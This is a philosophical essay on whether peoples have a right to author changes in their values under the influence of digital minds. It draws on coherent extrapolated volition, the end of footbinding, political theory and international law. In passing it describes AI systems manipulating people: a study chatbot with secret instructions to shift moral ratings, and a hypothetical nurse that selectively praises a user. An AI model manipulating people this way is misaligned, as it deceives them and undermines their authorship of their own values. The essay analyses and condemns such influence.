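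Yudkowsky illustrates the parts with a man called Fred. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so knowing more would change his request. Fred also wants to kill Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow. If Fred became more the person he wishes to be, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense. Growing up together matters because people form their views in argument with others, and a forecast of each person thinking alone would miss that.

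The AI would then act only where these extrapolated wishes cohere. A simple majority would not decide, since a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. In the essay's first scheme, preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about, and wishes too distant for people today to understand count more as warnings than as instructions. Yudkowsky revised the scheme while still writing it, and moved these rules out of the initial design in case they made it too hard to correct.

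The idea looks promising when applied to the town. The test would be what the residents would think of the duty if they knew everything about pain and nursing, had sat with the dying themselves and had argued it out for another century. Their contentment after thirty years would not settle the matter. But the answer might depend on whether the extrapolation starts from the residents as they were before the digital minds came, when they believed in the duty, or from their values today, which contact has already influenced. The reflexivity problem disappears only if both starting points give the same answer.

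Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable definitions of coherent extrapolated volition could settle on different final answers, each best by its own standard, and that the programmers' choice of definition would have a large effect on humanity. This doesn't trouble him as long as the result is a good place to live. That is a fair reply if all the answers are good, but someone asking whether a culture has grown or decayed needs to know which answer to use. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* shows how far apart the starting points can be by contrasting a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract question about a mathematical game. If the hunter-gatherer would come to share such an interest only through a particular education, a different education would presumably have given him different interests.

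The test may also have no answer, because people's extrapolated wishes might be unpredictable (which Yudkowsky calls spread), contradict themselves (muddle), or conflict with one another. He wants the AI to stop in that case, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the test cannot be used to judge the most divisive changes.

Another difficulty is who could check the result. Yudkowsky considers letting the programmers, or a single trusted judge, look at the predicted future before the AI acts on it, and then asks whether the past should have a veto. Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by much of the year 2000 if they had seen it, and he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A people that could inspect its descendants' values might reject improvements along with mistakes.

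Hypothetical approval also leaves out actual debate, which matters to self-government. Yudkowsky says that in ordinary life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and a politician who claims to know what Fred really wants deserves no trust. He thinks a superintelligence calls for different precautions. But even if someone could perfectly predict that the town would give up the duty after a century of argument, the town would not have had that argument, and it has to if it matters that a people directs its own values.

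### How footbinding ended in China

The end of footbinding is an example of a people changing a value after contact with outsiders. For most of a thousand years, Chinese families bent their daughters' toes under the sole at about age six to eight and bandaged the foot tightly, until it was about four inches long. Perhaps one girl in ten died of it. By 1835, between 50% and 80% of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the place.

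The Manchu rulers, themselves conquerors from outside, tried and failed to abolish footbinding in 1665 and 1847. Influential Chinese writers condemned it throughout the nineteenth century with no visible effect, but then it collapsed. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, Mackie gives the share with bound feet as 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. An article by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, excerpted in Big Think's *How to Change Society*, gives the first and last figures by year of birth, which makes better sense, since a girl whose feet were bound in 1895 still had bound feet in 1919. The change took place in daughters, but their mothers decided it. Unlike the adults in the town who never knew the old duty, most of these mothers had bound feet themselves.

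Mackie explains footbinding as a convention, like driving on one side of the road. Families bound their daughters' feet because other families' sons would not marry them otherwise, so even parents who thought the custom useless went along. One family could not stop alone, but a group could if its members promised both to leave their daughters' feet natural and to forbid their sons to marry women with bound feet. Above a certain size, which he calls k, such a group is better off despite having fewer matches to choose from. Beyond a tipping point, t, natural feet become the better choice for every family, including those that never pledged. Teaching people about the harm lowers both numbers. Once t falls below the number of families already pledged, the rest follow quickly.

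When a whole culture changes, each switch makes the next one easier, so a custom can survive decades of criticism and then disappear within a generation. The two-state model doesn't capture this because it keeps the switching rates x and y constant, so change slows as it nears its end.

Outsiders did much to help end footbinding in China. Missionaries founded the first society against it in 1874, for their converts, and borrowed its pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. Western women founded a national Natural Foot Society in Shanghai in 1895, aimed at the Chinese elite outside the churches. Reformers told people that no other country bound women's feet, which gave families a comparison for their own custom. Mackie thinks people stuck in a bad convention may have forgotten that any other exists, and that they need to encounter an alternative to escape, though this alone isn't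 enough. But Chinese reformers took over the campaign. A Chinese society with headquarters in Shanghai from 1897 eventually had 300,000 members, and in 1908 a committee of Chinese women took over leadership of the Natural Foot Society. The new republic banned footbinding in 1912, and its ban succeeded in many places, unlike the earlier imperial bans.

Appiah agrees that the pledges were essential. The blog post *How does repugnance change over time? (2010)* quotes him as writing that if families bound feet because it was normal, reformers "had to change what was normal". He gives honour more weight than Mackie does. According to Anisfield-Wolf, which runs a book prize, he denies that such customs ended because people were "bowled over by new moral arguments", since footbinding had always been painfully crippling. Educated Chinese had come to feel ashamed that foreigners thought their country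 backward. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books writes that Appiah explains the end of duelling in Britain and of the slave trade in the same way, and that the reviewer's friends were highly sceptical.

A campaign by outsiders could also fail badly. In 1929 the Church of Scotland's mission in colonial Kenya, which had worked successfully among the Kikuyu for years, began a drive against female circumcision. According to Appiah in *The Art of Social Change* (2010), large numbers of Kikuyu left the church, the main anticolonial organisation attacked the church's policy, and the custom became a nationalist cause. Mackie later described a more successful case in Senegal, where villagers who had never heard of his theory reinvented the pledge. The village of Malicounda gave up the custom, and nearby villages deliberated and then devised pledges of their own.

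The anthropologist Hill Gates disputes how much the Chinese campaigners achieved. Hardly any of the women in her surveys remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding. She found that footbinding had been more common where girls did work they could do with bound feet, such as making cloth at home, and argues that it declined when factory goods made that work worthless. Mackie replies that the two accounts are compatible and that the societies may have influenced villages indirectly. If Gates is right about the countryside, only people in the cities debated the custom, and many rural families gave it up because it was no longer useful. Home nursing might end for the same sort of reason.

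Almost everyone now thinks it was good that footbinding ended, and this judgement doesn't depend only on modern values. Some Chinese people already opposed the custom in 1865 and followed it only to secure a proper marriage, and parents had always known that it hurt. To a large extent, the reformers let people act on values they already had. But the change also hurt women whose feet were already bound, who lived on for decades in a country that had become ashamed of them. *Revisiting Footbinding*, an article in a student journal, quotes the historian Dorothy Ko's remark that no decree could truly end footbinding "until the individual lives have expired one by one".

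### Conditions for collective authorship

These cases suggest what it might take for a people to be the author of a change in its values, as a person can be. A people doesn't reflect with one mind, so the conditions have to concern how its members deal with one another and with outsiders. Five conditions seem plausible, though each gets some cases wrong.

A people's approval counts only if its members could have withheld it, so they must be free to argue against a change, or against the custom it replaces, without being punished. This condition rules out a regime that silences objectors, but it allows many changes that look wrong, including the town's move to cruelty after fair debate. The Somali students might all have spoken their minds and still continued a practice that most of them opposed. Six-year-old girls had no part in the debate about binding their feet.

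People also need to see another way of living that they could join, or they can't test what they believe. Seeing unmarried daughters with natural feet, and families willing to accept them as brides, influenced Chinese parents more than a century of essays did. Applied strictly, though, this condition would count against China today, where nobody can see footbinding as a living option and nobody should want to. It makes more sense to apply the condition only while people are still deciding whether to change. Some alternatives are also hard to keep available for comparison because they need nearly everyone to take part, as home nursing did when it relied on neighbours and employers.

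It is harder to specify how fast a culture should change. People need time to argue, and the old and young need to overlap for long enough to answer each other. Sahoo concedes that the citizen assemblies he favours, which would meet on 18-month cycles, could not keep up with AI. But a rule against fast change would condemn the end of footbinding, which went from near universal to absent among girls in a generation or so. The argument had begun much earlier, and Mackie notes that attitudes can shift for years before behaviour does, so the length of the debate is a better measure than the speed of the collapse. Slow change doesn't guarantee a debate either. In the model, believers lose their majority only after 27 years, which leaves plenty of time for debate but gives nobody a particular reason to start one. Delay can also do harm, since each extra year of discussion in China meant another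 year of girls having their feet broken.

In the model, a change is reversible as long as y is above zero, because some people are still rediscovering the old value and a town that regrets its choice can return to it. If y falls to zero, the share of believers shrinks towards nothing however small x is. Old books and a few remaining practitioners can keep y above zero. But people rightly want some changes to be hard to undo, which is why countries write the abolition of slavery into their constitutions. The condition should therefore protect a people's ability to reopen a question, without requiring that going back be as easy as going forward. It does not help individuals whose own change is permanent, such as a woman with bound feet.

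Finally, no single party should control the process, because whoever sets x and y determines the outcome. In China, missionaries, Western women, Chinese reformers, rival officials and thousands of families all influenced what happened to footbinding, and none of them could have decided it alone. This condition wrongly rules out a good change that one legitimate government pushes through, and it also wrongly accepts changes that nobody directs. If cheap factory cloth ended footbinding in the villages, no party controlled the change, but the villagers hardly chose it either. A dozen competing AI companies could produce a similar result without any agreement, if they trained their systems on much the same text and the systems all came to lean the same way.

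Since every condition fails somewhere, it is more reasonable to treat them as evidence of authorship, which comes in degrees, than as a checklist. Control by one party and the absence of alternatives are probably the most serious failures, because people who can see another way of life and face no dominant influence can repair the other defects later. The details missing from the town's story therefore matter a great deal. If one company made all the nurses, and the nurses praised each family for handing over the work, the town's approval after thirty years would be little evidence that it authored the change. The same level of approval would deserve much more weight if the nurses came from several makers, some families went on nursing at home with their neighbours' help, and the town argued about the matter every winter.

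## The case for a people's right to author its own values

The town could meet every condition for authorship just by luck, since one company might later buy all the makers of the nurses and set every nurse to praise the same choice. A right would mean that somebody had a duty not to do this. Philosophers writing about nations, immigration, genetic engineering and slavery have made four arguments that come close to supporting such a right.

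### The wellbeing of members

In *National Self-Determination*, Margalit and Raz (1990) defend the right of what they call encompassing groups to decide whether their territory should be a state. The culture of such a group covers many parts of life, and its members don't have to achieve anything to belong.

1. People live well by succeeding in worthwhile work, relationships and pastimes, and the culture they grow up in largely determines which of these are open to them.
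2. If that culture decays, or others despise it, its members have fewer and worse options and find it harder to respect themselves.
3. Some groups can protect their culture only by governing themselves, and their members are best placed to judge when this is so.
4. Such a group should therefore have the right to decide whether to govern itself.

Margalit and Raz's conclusion is about statehood, but they base it on the wider value of self-government, which includes a group's ability to shape its own social environment and development. A right to direct how its values change is a natural extension. This right would determine who decides, not which decision is best, and on their account the group's decision binds others even if it is wrong.

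They attach several conditions to the right. An overwhelming majority of the group must have a settled wish for independence. The group's reason must be to protect its culture and self-respect, so the province of Katanga could not claim the right in order to keep its uranium mines. The new state must be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights, and there must be measures to limit serious damage to other countries.

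The claim that members judge best is the one digital minds threaten most. A mind that had studied every culture on record might predict better than the townspeople whether they would regret giving up home nursing. Margalit and Raz themselves think an impartial tribunal would decide such questions far better than a group judging its own cause. They prefer the group only because no tribunal has reliable means of enforcement. If digital minds could serve as the tribunal, the argument would seem to favour letting them decide.

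Digital minds could not be impartial about their own influence, and neither could their makers. Part of the judgment is whether people feel at home and respected, and Margalit and Raz treat people's own responses on such matters as final, up to a point. But they allow that independent observers may be more reliable about future dangers. The right they defend would therefore weaken if a people had advisers who were both better informed and neutral.

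They also assume a world much like the present one, and call it pointless to speculate about a world with a different basic social constitution. Living among digital minds might eventually produce such a world. At first, though, people would still grow up in nations, tribes and religions, and the premises would still be true of them.

### Control over a public culture

Miller (2024), in *Immigration*, starts from a different interest. Citizens want to shape how their public culture develops, including its values, so that they can see themselves as carrying on a tradition. Newcomers with other values change that culture, whether or not they intend to. Would-be immigrants have a strong interest in entering but no right to enter, unless they are fleeing threats to their basic rights. Miller concludes that citizens may limit the number of newcomers.

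Miller's opponents reply that public cultures always change, so it shouldn't matter which one a people ends up with as long as it works. Miller answers with the example of language. People have good economic reasons to use English, and if enough of them do, the national language may wither within two or three generations, leaving its literature readable only in translation. The country would still have a working culture, but its people would have lost something they had reason to care about. He adds that people feel at home partly because the buildings and landscape around them show the work of ancestors whose values they recognise. He doesn't oppose all change, and thinks the most valuable cultures are those that can adapt.

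This explains why people care which culture they have, but it doesn't show that anyone owes it to them. Miller himself argues against a general right to migrate by pointing out that wanting something, such as an Aston Martin, puts nobody else under an obligation. By the same standard, he shows that citizens have good reason to try to control their culture, but not that others must let them succeed. That is enough for immigration, because a state already controls its border. It helps a people less if they have no state, or if their contact with digital minds comes through their phones.

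In *Populist Multiculturalism*, Patten argues that people have a right to fair treatment of their cultural attachments, but no general right to preserve a culture. Fair treatment normally means that the state should recognise each culture equally. He thinks majorities may protect their own culture in three situations. They may repair the effects of past domination. They may solve a collective action problem, as when Quebec parents want French to survive but each has a reason to school a child in English. And they may consider their culture when several answers would wrong nobody, as when a small country decides whether to join the European Union.

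The town that stopped nursing its dying has a collective action problem if most households wanted the custom to last but each was better off using a digital nurse. Whether to invite digital minds in seems more like a choice people are free to make either way, unless the digital minds themselves have a claim to come.

### Authors of our own lives

In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) worries about parents choosing their children's genes. According to the Times Higher Education review *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, he holds that people can take part in moral life only if each can see herself as the author of her own life history and treats others the same way. He argues that genetic design threatens this. A boy whose parents push him towards the violin can argue with them and give it up. If they chose his genes with the violin in mind, their intention is built into him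 in a way he can't contest, and he can never do the same to them. Habermas concludes that parents should not choose their children's genes except to prevent serious disease.

The argument extends fairly naturally to a people. A company that tunes a million AI tutors decides much of what a generation will care about, without the children having any say. Habermas fears that one generation could shape the next without having to answer for it, because the influence runs only one way. That concern applies to the company at least as well as to the parents.

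A people can author its values without choosing where it starts, just as a person can author her life without choosing her genes, her language or her first school. This lack of choice is the obvious objection to authorship, and Habermas finds a good answer in Kierkegaard, whom he quotes as writing that an ethical person is "his own editor". Such a person takes over a history he did not choose, regrets parts of it, and continues only what he can own without shame. The town inherited the duty to nurse the dying, and it would author its values by deciding what to keep of that duty.

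A harder objection is that digital minds influence people mostly by talking to them, and Habermas accepts that kind of influence. A child can argue with a digital tutor as the boy argued with his parents. I think this objection narrows the argument but doesn't defeat it. The narrower argument rules out influence that people can't answer, such as secret instructions or a habit of praise that nobody notices. It primarily protects each member's authorship of their own values. It protects a people's authorship only because someone who wants to refuse a value needs other people and other ideas to draw on.

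### A kindly master

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, revives a Roman idea of freedom. An agent interferes in someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates someone if it can interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. An employer who could fire workers for their politics but lets them speak at election time still dominates them, because they speak by permission. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit describes the Romans' own image of this, a slave whose master is kindly and gentle. Applied to digital minds, the argument would be:

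1. People are unfree in an important choice if another agent can interfere in it at will, however kindly that agent behaves.
2. Deceiving people, or manipulating how they understand their options, is interference.
3. Some digital minds, or the companies that control them, may become able to do this to a whole people.
4. That people would then be unfree, even if nobody ever used the power.

The other three arguments have difficulty explaining what is wrong with a superior who means well and does well. For Pettit, the superior's benevolence makes no difference, because the people would still hold their values only as long as the superior let them.

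This argument doesn't condemn a digital mind merely for being able to manipulate people, as long as something reliably checks that power. A mind that understands people well enough to help them may understand them well enough to manipulate them, and it can't give up one ability without the other. Pettit doesn't ask for complete insulation from such power, only that people have enough security to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He thinks social norms sometimes provide that security where the law doesn't.

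The argument also helps identify who dominates. Pettit holds that agents must know of their power to dominate, so a recommender system that knows nothing does not dominate anyone, though the company that runs it may. If engineers built a mind that could not manipulate anyone, the power would pass to whoever could rebuild it.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper complaint is about inferiority, one person standing below another in a hierarchy. As Pettit reports the view, it applies only between natural persons who deal with one another, and ranking a person below a collective body would be a category mistake. A people shaped by a company would then have no such complaint. Pettit's account is therefore more useful here, although he agrees that dominating a group matters only because of what it does to the members.

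### What international law gives

In 1966 the United Nations General Assembly adopted two human rights covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Under their shared first article, all peoples have the right of self-determination, by which they determine their political status and "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". Neither covenant defines a people. The states that have joined must respect and promote this right.

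The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the civil and political covenant, interprets the duty as covering peoples everywhere, not only a state's own. But it does not accept complaints from individuals under the article. When Bernard Ominayak, chief of the Lubicon Lake Band in Canada, brought one, the Committee decided in 1990 that he could not claim as an individual to be a victim of a breach of the article. It instead considered his case under Article 27, which protects the right of members of minorities to enjoy their own culture together.

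The word "freely" could support an argument about digital minds, since a people under hidden influence arguably doesn't pursue its cultural development freely. The article would most plainly apply to a government that used AI to reshape another people's values, and it might apply to one that let its companies do so. It puts no direct duty on the companies or on digital minds.

The article does not fit humanity as a whole well. The right belongs to peoples, each of which holds it in a world of other peoples and states, and no state exists outside humanity to owe humanity anything. Governments can make humanity a holder of rights in law when they want to. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea vests the minerals of the deep seabed in mankind as a whole and sets up an authority to act on its behalf, but no treaty does the same for values.

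Humanity may still have something to hold in common. In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger describe humanity as a set of ideals about who people are and want to be, which each generation inherits and alters. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for ideals that many cultures share. They acknowledge that who should have the power to reshape humanity is a political question. That question would have to be answered before anyone could claim the right in humanity's name.

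The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, is closer in content. Article 8 gives indigenous peoples and individuals a right not to suffer forced assimilation or the destruction of their culture. States must provide effective ways to prevent and redress any action that has the aim or effect of depriving these peoples of their cultural values. This covers unintended effects, whoever causes them. A Machiguenga village could therefore ask Peru for protection from a foreign company whose tutors were accidentally weakening the village's values.

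Even so, Peru could reply that families who chose the tutors have not been deprived of anything, and the text doesn't settle whether they have. The Declaration is not a treaty, so it doesn't bind states by itself. It gives no rights to Icelanders or Quebecers as such, or to humanity, because its rights belong to indigenous peoples and its drafters were responding to what other humans had done to them.

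### What the right would forbid

Habermas's and Pettit's philosophical arguments support a people's claim that others not do certain things to it. Those of Miller and Patten support a permission for the people to set the terms of contact, whether or not anyone has wronged it. Under that permission, the people may regulate some kinds of influence that do not violate its claim.

Coercion violates this right. If the digital minds ran the town's only hospital and refused to treat families who kept nursing at home, they would be threatening people into changing their values. Offering a free nurse is not coercion, because a family that declines is no worse off than before. The main exception to the rule against coercion is force that protects someone from serious harm.

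Manipulation also violates this right, since it works by misrepresenting people's options or keeping them from noticing what is happening. Teng and colleagues' chatbot, which had secret instructions to move people's moral ratings, is a clear small-scale example. The nurse that praised Marta only when she went home is a milder one. Manipulation is still wrong when the result is good, though the result may matter more. Tricking a town out of its bigotry violates the town's right to author its own values, but the people the town used to persecute may reasonably not care.

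Honest argument is a harder case. A digital mind might tell no lies, hide nothing, answer every question, and win over a whole town in a month. By Pettit's definition it would not have interfered, because it left every option in place and described each one truthfully. Forbidding it would keep good reasons from people, which is a poor way to treat them as authors of their own values.

But suppose the same mind could have won the town over to the opposite view just as easily, also by saying only true things. Then the outcome depended on which side it chose, not on the merits. Lyu and colleagues' two moral advisers ran on the same model, and each strengthened the outlook it argued from, so current systems seem able to push in either direction. A people should therefore worry more about honest persuasion when the persuader could succeed as well with a bad case, because it then holds the kind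 of power Pettit objects to, even while it behaves honestly. Silencing the argument would go too far, but that power needs a check, such as other advisers who disagree and enough time to hear them.

Digital minds do not violate the right merely by setting an example. If they care for one another in a way the townspeople come to admire, they have not interfered with anyone. Chinese families who left their daughters' feet unbound changed other families in this way. The town may still use its permission to respond, perhaps by giving paid leave to those who nurse at home. But the example of a visibly better nurse could change the town more than any speech, so the strongest influence may be the one the right restricts least.

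### Outsiders whose morals really are better

All this would look different if the digital minds were right. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to know human beings well and conclude that things will go better without humanity. Williams thought the right response was to ask "Which side are you on?" of any philosopher who felt bound to weigh the aliens' case impartially and join them if it held up.

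He denied that this was mere bigotry. Human beings matter from a human point of view, and he thought there was no cosmic point of view from which they might not matter. He also rejected the comparison with racism, because racists usually offer some further reason for what they do, such as a claim about intelligence, whereas "it's a human being" is a reason that needs no support.

Peter Singer replied that people have always asked which side someone is on in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to stop anyone from considering whether their own side is right. Julian Savulescu, writing about what humans would owe to enhanced beings, also treats a preference for one's own species as a prejudice, and thinks that what matters is what a being is like. They seem right that loyalty can't settle a moral question. If the digital minds' better morality concerned how people treat animals, a despised minority,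 or digital minds themselves, those who suffer from that treatment would also need someone on their side.

Williams's case is also about removal, which is most of what makes it persuasive. A people can survive a reform of its values, as Quebec did, so reformers might be on the people's side.

A better defence of the right is that being right doesn't give someone the authority to decide for others. This defence doesn't need to claim that human values are as good as those of digital minds. A doctor may know better than a patient and still need the patient's consent, and Margalit and Raz's right to decide is likewise a right to make mistakes. A people may keep an inferior view of what children owe their parents even after hearing a better one, but it may not keep slaves. Outsiders who step in to free slaves are acting on the slaves' own claims, so they don't need a general right to improve the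 slaveholders.

Footbinding lies between these cases, since mothers decided and daughters suffered. If digital minds could have ended it in 1835 by secretly altering what Chinese parents found beautiful, it would be hard to maintain that the parents' authorship was worth another seventy years of broken feet. The right should probably have given way if secret influence had been the only means. But minds that understood conventions as Mackie does could have openly taught people then to make the pledges that later helped to end the custom within a generation, so respecting authorship would have prolonged it by far less than seventy years.

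A people also can't easily check reformers' claims to moral superiority. If its members still see no merit in a new value after a full argument, they have only the reformers' word that it is better, and earlier reformers, including many missionaries, were just as sure. A rule against secretly reforming a people's values is therefore sensible even if some secret reforms would be improvements.

### Who holds the right and whom it binds

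Many liberals hold that only individuals have rights. The arguments here mostly begin with individuals too, since Margalit and Raz hold that a group's interests matter morally because of their value to people. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz explains how a group can still have a right. A right exists when an interest is strong enough to put others under a duty. A collective right exists when members share an interest in a public good, and their combined interests are enough to create a duty although no single member's would be. One daughter's wish for neighbours who will sit up with her mother doesn't oblige a company to do anything, but the same interest in ten thousand people might oblige it not to dismantle the custom by stealth. Even when each household chooses freely, the town can lose a shared good that no household could have or give up alone.

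Margalit and Raz accept that, other things being equal, a larger group has a stronger claim. This is awkward because the smallest peoples would then have the weakest claims, though they may be the most exposed. And if a digital mind has interests, a company could copy that mind to multiply the claims on its own side.

A more practical worry is that leaders will use a people's right against its own members. Cushing, in *Reaching For My Gun*, thinks political philosophers should stop using the word "culture" because it is too vague and because elites use it as a "forcefield" against criticism. He argues that most people just live in a culture while a minority uses it to its own advantage, and that protecting it rewards the old for making the young conform. He cites a Kenyan woman who circumcised girls for a living and responded to a bill against harmful customs by lamenting, "We're losing our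 culture." He also mentions Native American nations that deny membership to African Americans descended from their slaves.

Cushing is right about how people abuse the word. But a right of authorship requires a group with institutions through which members can argue and decide, not a culture with clear boundaries. A council that silences the young violates its own people's right of authorship. The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples likewise requires those who exercise its rights to respect everyone's human rights.

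The harder case is a fair decision that some members dislike. Patten thinks it would be unfair for a few people to block something most members value if protecting it would burden those few only slightly. But if the dissenters are many or the burden on them is heavy, he thinks it is unfair to recruit them into preserving something they don't care about, because "they have their own lives to lead". On that view, the town could tax everyone a little to support home nursing, but it could not stop a daughter from hiring the better nurse while her mother was in pain.

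In a post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan rejects any right to one's culture because "culture is… other people". A culture, he says, consists of whom others marry, what they eat and how they bring up their children, so a right to keep it would be a right to control those choices. His parents, born in the 1930s, have lost the America they grew up in, but he thinks nobody wronged them. They may complain and try to persuade the young, but not force them.

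This argument succeeds against a right to preservation. It doesn't defeat the claim against manipulation, because someone who objects to a company secretly steering her neighbours isn't asking to steer them herself. Caplan's own position needs such a claim, since the competition between ways of life that he favours is fair only if people can see what is competing for them. He would still object to letting the town set terms of contact, which is part of the old disagreement about how far a majority may regulate individual choices. Patten's limits seem a reasonable compromise, though a strict libertarian won't accept them.

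Finally, digital minds may have claims of their own. If some of them are conscious and can reason, a people can't ignore their interest in speaking. Miller holds that a state owes an explanation even to the immigrants it turns away, and that it must make those it admits for the long term full and equal citizens, with a vote. By this standard, a town that had lived with digital minds for thirty years would have to let them take part in its argument about nursing.

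Letting digital minds participate poses a problem because it would change the makeup of the people who hold the right. According to a review in La Vie des idées of Miller's later book, he worries that immigration changes who makes up the sovereign people and so makes its control over its future less certain. Digital minds would change the people's makeup much faster if each copy had a vote.

Pettit's conditions on basic liberties suggest how a people might treat digital minds fairly without being overwhelmed by their speech. He counts communicating with others as a basic liberty, but requires that each person's exercise of a liberty be compatible with everyone else's. A digital mind could have the same freedom as anyone else to speak in the town meeting, but not a freedom to hold private conversations with every voter at once, because nobody else could enjoy that freedom at the same time.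 This limits the scale of its speech, whatever opinions it holds.

People can also dominate digital minds. A digital mind whose maker can retrain it, or whose town can switch it off, depends on someone else's will as completely as the Roman slave did. If it is a person, its complaint is at least as serious as the town's. It also can't be an independent voice in the town's debates, since it might say only what keeps it running.

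## The objection that protection would freeze humanity

The freezing objection is that a people with the power to turn away outside influence would usually use it to stay exactly as it is, because shielding its values from digital minds also shields them from correction. Critics of cultural rights developed most of this argument in debates about minorities and immigrants.

### Snapshots and endangered species

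Waldron (1992), in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, argued that people who set out to preserve a culture often choose a favourite version of it and insist that this version must last, whatever happens around it. Cultures have always adapted, through trade, war and merging with their neighbours. Waldron thought that shielding a culture from change takes away its means of coping with the outside world. Drawing on the novelist Salman Rushdie's picture of the modern self, he held that people can live well on stories and customs from many cultures without belonging to any one of them. He also warned that loyalty to a community can involve old hatreds as much as old traditions.

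If the town had passed a law in the first year of contact requiring families to nurse their dying at home, the law would have frozen the custom as it stood that year, including the medicines used and the way sons and daughters divided the work. Earlier generations had presumably nursed their dying differently.

Scheffler also starts from the fact that cultures are always changing. In *Immigration and the significance of culture* (Scheffler, 2009; first published 2007), he points out that immigration changes both the newcomers and the country they join, and he concludes that neither side has a general right to prevent this. People may legitimately preserve a tradition by extending it creatively rather than merely copying the past. Miller, by contrast, thinks citizens may limit immigration partly to keep control of how their culture develops. On Scheffler's view, the town would have no general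 right to turn digital minds away just to save home nursing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Cultural Heritage*, defenders of preservation are often accused of treating cultures as static wholes with sharp boundaries. Cultures do change constantly, but that doesn't make every change acceptable, just as people can object to being poisoned even though their bodies are always changing.

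Habermas, in *Struggles for Recognition*, makes a different objection, which would apply even if cultures changed slowly. He was answering Charles Taylor, who had defended Quebec's language laws and wanted policies to ensure that future generations would go on identifying as French speakers. Habermas replied that cultures can't be conserved the way species are. Conservationists can save a species without asking the animals, but a culture lasts only if it convinces the people it has formed to continue it. A state can make this possible, but if it guarantees the culture's survival, it takes away the members' "freedom to say yes or no". Habermas therefore thinks that traditions, even those of the Amish, can last only if they withstand criticism and let later generations learn from others or leave altogether.

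He still thinks cultures deserve some protection. People form their identities within shared ways of life, so respecting a person requires some protection of the setting that formed them. That may involve subsidies or self-government, and indigenous peoples have a special claim because the majority took over their country. The claim to protection doesn't depend on how excellent the culture is, so a people wouldn't have to show that its values were as good as those of digital minds. But it couldn't ask for a guarantee that its grandchildren would share its values.

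### Mistakes that nobody has noticed yet

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. Whole ages have been as fallible as individuals, and have held opinions that later ages found false and even absurd. Ammann extends this argument to values. Since people have so often been wrong about what is right, they should act on their best present understanding while keeping their ability to change it.

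Present values probably contain serious errors too. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in 2015 that almost every past society did terrible things it thought acceptable, and that there are so many ways to go wrong that avoiding all of them would be remarkable luck. If ten common practices each have an independent 90% chance of being harmless, the chance that all ten are harmless is only about 35% (0.9^10). In this invented example, someone could reasonably defend each practice separately and still doubt that all ten are harmless.

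Outsiders may notice such errors first because they neither benefit from a custom nor grew up with it. Digital minds don't eat meat, for example, and might judge the treatment of farm animals more clearly than people who do. They would see even more clearly how humans treat digital minds, but they would also have a stake in that judgment.

But today's language models learned largely from human writing and may have absorbed the same blind spots. An outsider's agreement or disagreement is informative to the extent that the outsider's view is independent. Mill's argument also applies to the advisers, who are fallible too. His argument depends on people hearing opponents who believe what they argue, and he thought even a true opinion becomes a dead dogma if nobody contests it. If an adviser were so persuasive that nobody in town still disagreed with it, the town would be no better at finding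 its mistakes than it would be under a censor.

### Protecting the process and leaving the content open

The most common reply is that protection can restrict how values change without restricting what they become. Kymlicka's distinction between a culture's character and its existence is one version of this reply. A town that forbids secret influence does not freeze its values, because any of them can still change openly. The ban also respects Habermas's freedom to say no.

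Scheffler could answer that ordinary liberal freedoms are enough. People who are free to speak, associate and live as they like can adapt their traditions themselves, so a people needs no further right. In a draft chapter, *Cultural Success* (Patten, 2008), Patten accepts that a culture needs freedom to adapt but replies that some adaptations require public institutions to act for everyone. The town might have liked to keep home nursing in a new form, with the digital nurse handling pain and the family sitting up at night. That would have needed paid leave and perhaps training, which no single household could arrange. Without some power to act together, the town could only choose between the old custom and whatever the nurses' makers sold. In such cases, protection gives a culture more ways to change.

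A people also needs some control over the terms on which outsiders arrive. Kant thought that foreigners had a right to visit a country and offer to trade, and he condemned European empires for going beyond this in their treatment of indigenous peoples. *Cosmopolitan Right, Indigenous Peoples, and the Risks of Cultural Interaction* (Waligore 2009) argues that Waldron's attempt to expand Kant's idea would weaken it as a criticism of colonialism. Under Kant's narrower version, digital minds or their makers could offer their services to the town, and the town could decline.

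Still, a rule about process is not neutral, because it protects open argument, equal voice and the freedom to dissent, which some peoples have rejected. A town might debate for ten years and freely decide that a prophet should settle every future question. Forbidding this would freeze at least one part of the town's values, while allowing it would let one generation end the process for all later ones. Forbidding it seems better, because the later generations took no part in the decision, but a defender of the rule should admit that this restricts the content of the town's values.

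### What delay costs

Even a fair process takes time, and while people argue, the old values keep harming the people they already harm. Whether a compulsory wait is worthwhile depends mostly on how long mistakes last. Suppose a town considers ten changes in its values, of which eight are good and two are bad. Each good change would improve life by one unit a year, and each bad one would worsen it by one unit a year until the town reversed it. If every change must wait five years, the town loses 8 × 5 = 40 units of improvement. Suppose the extra time leads people to reject one of the bad changes. If the town would otherwise have reversed it after ten years, the wait prevents only 10 units of harm, but if it would have lasted a century, the wait prevents 100. With these invented numbers, the wait is worthwhile only if the bad change would have lasted more than forty years.

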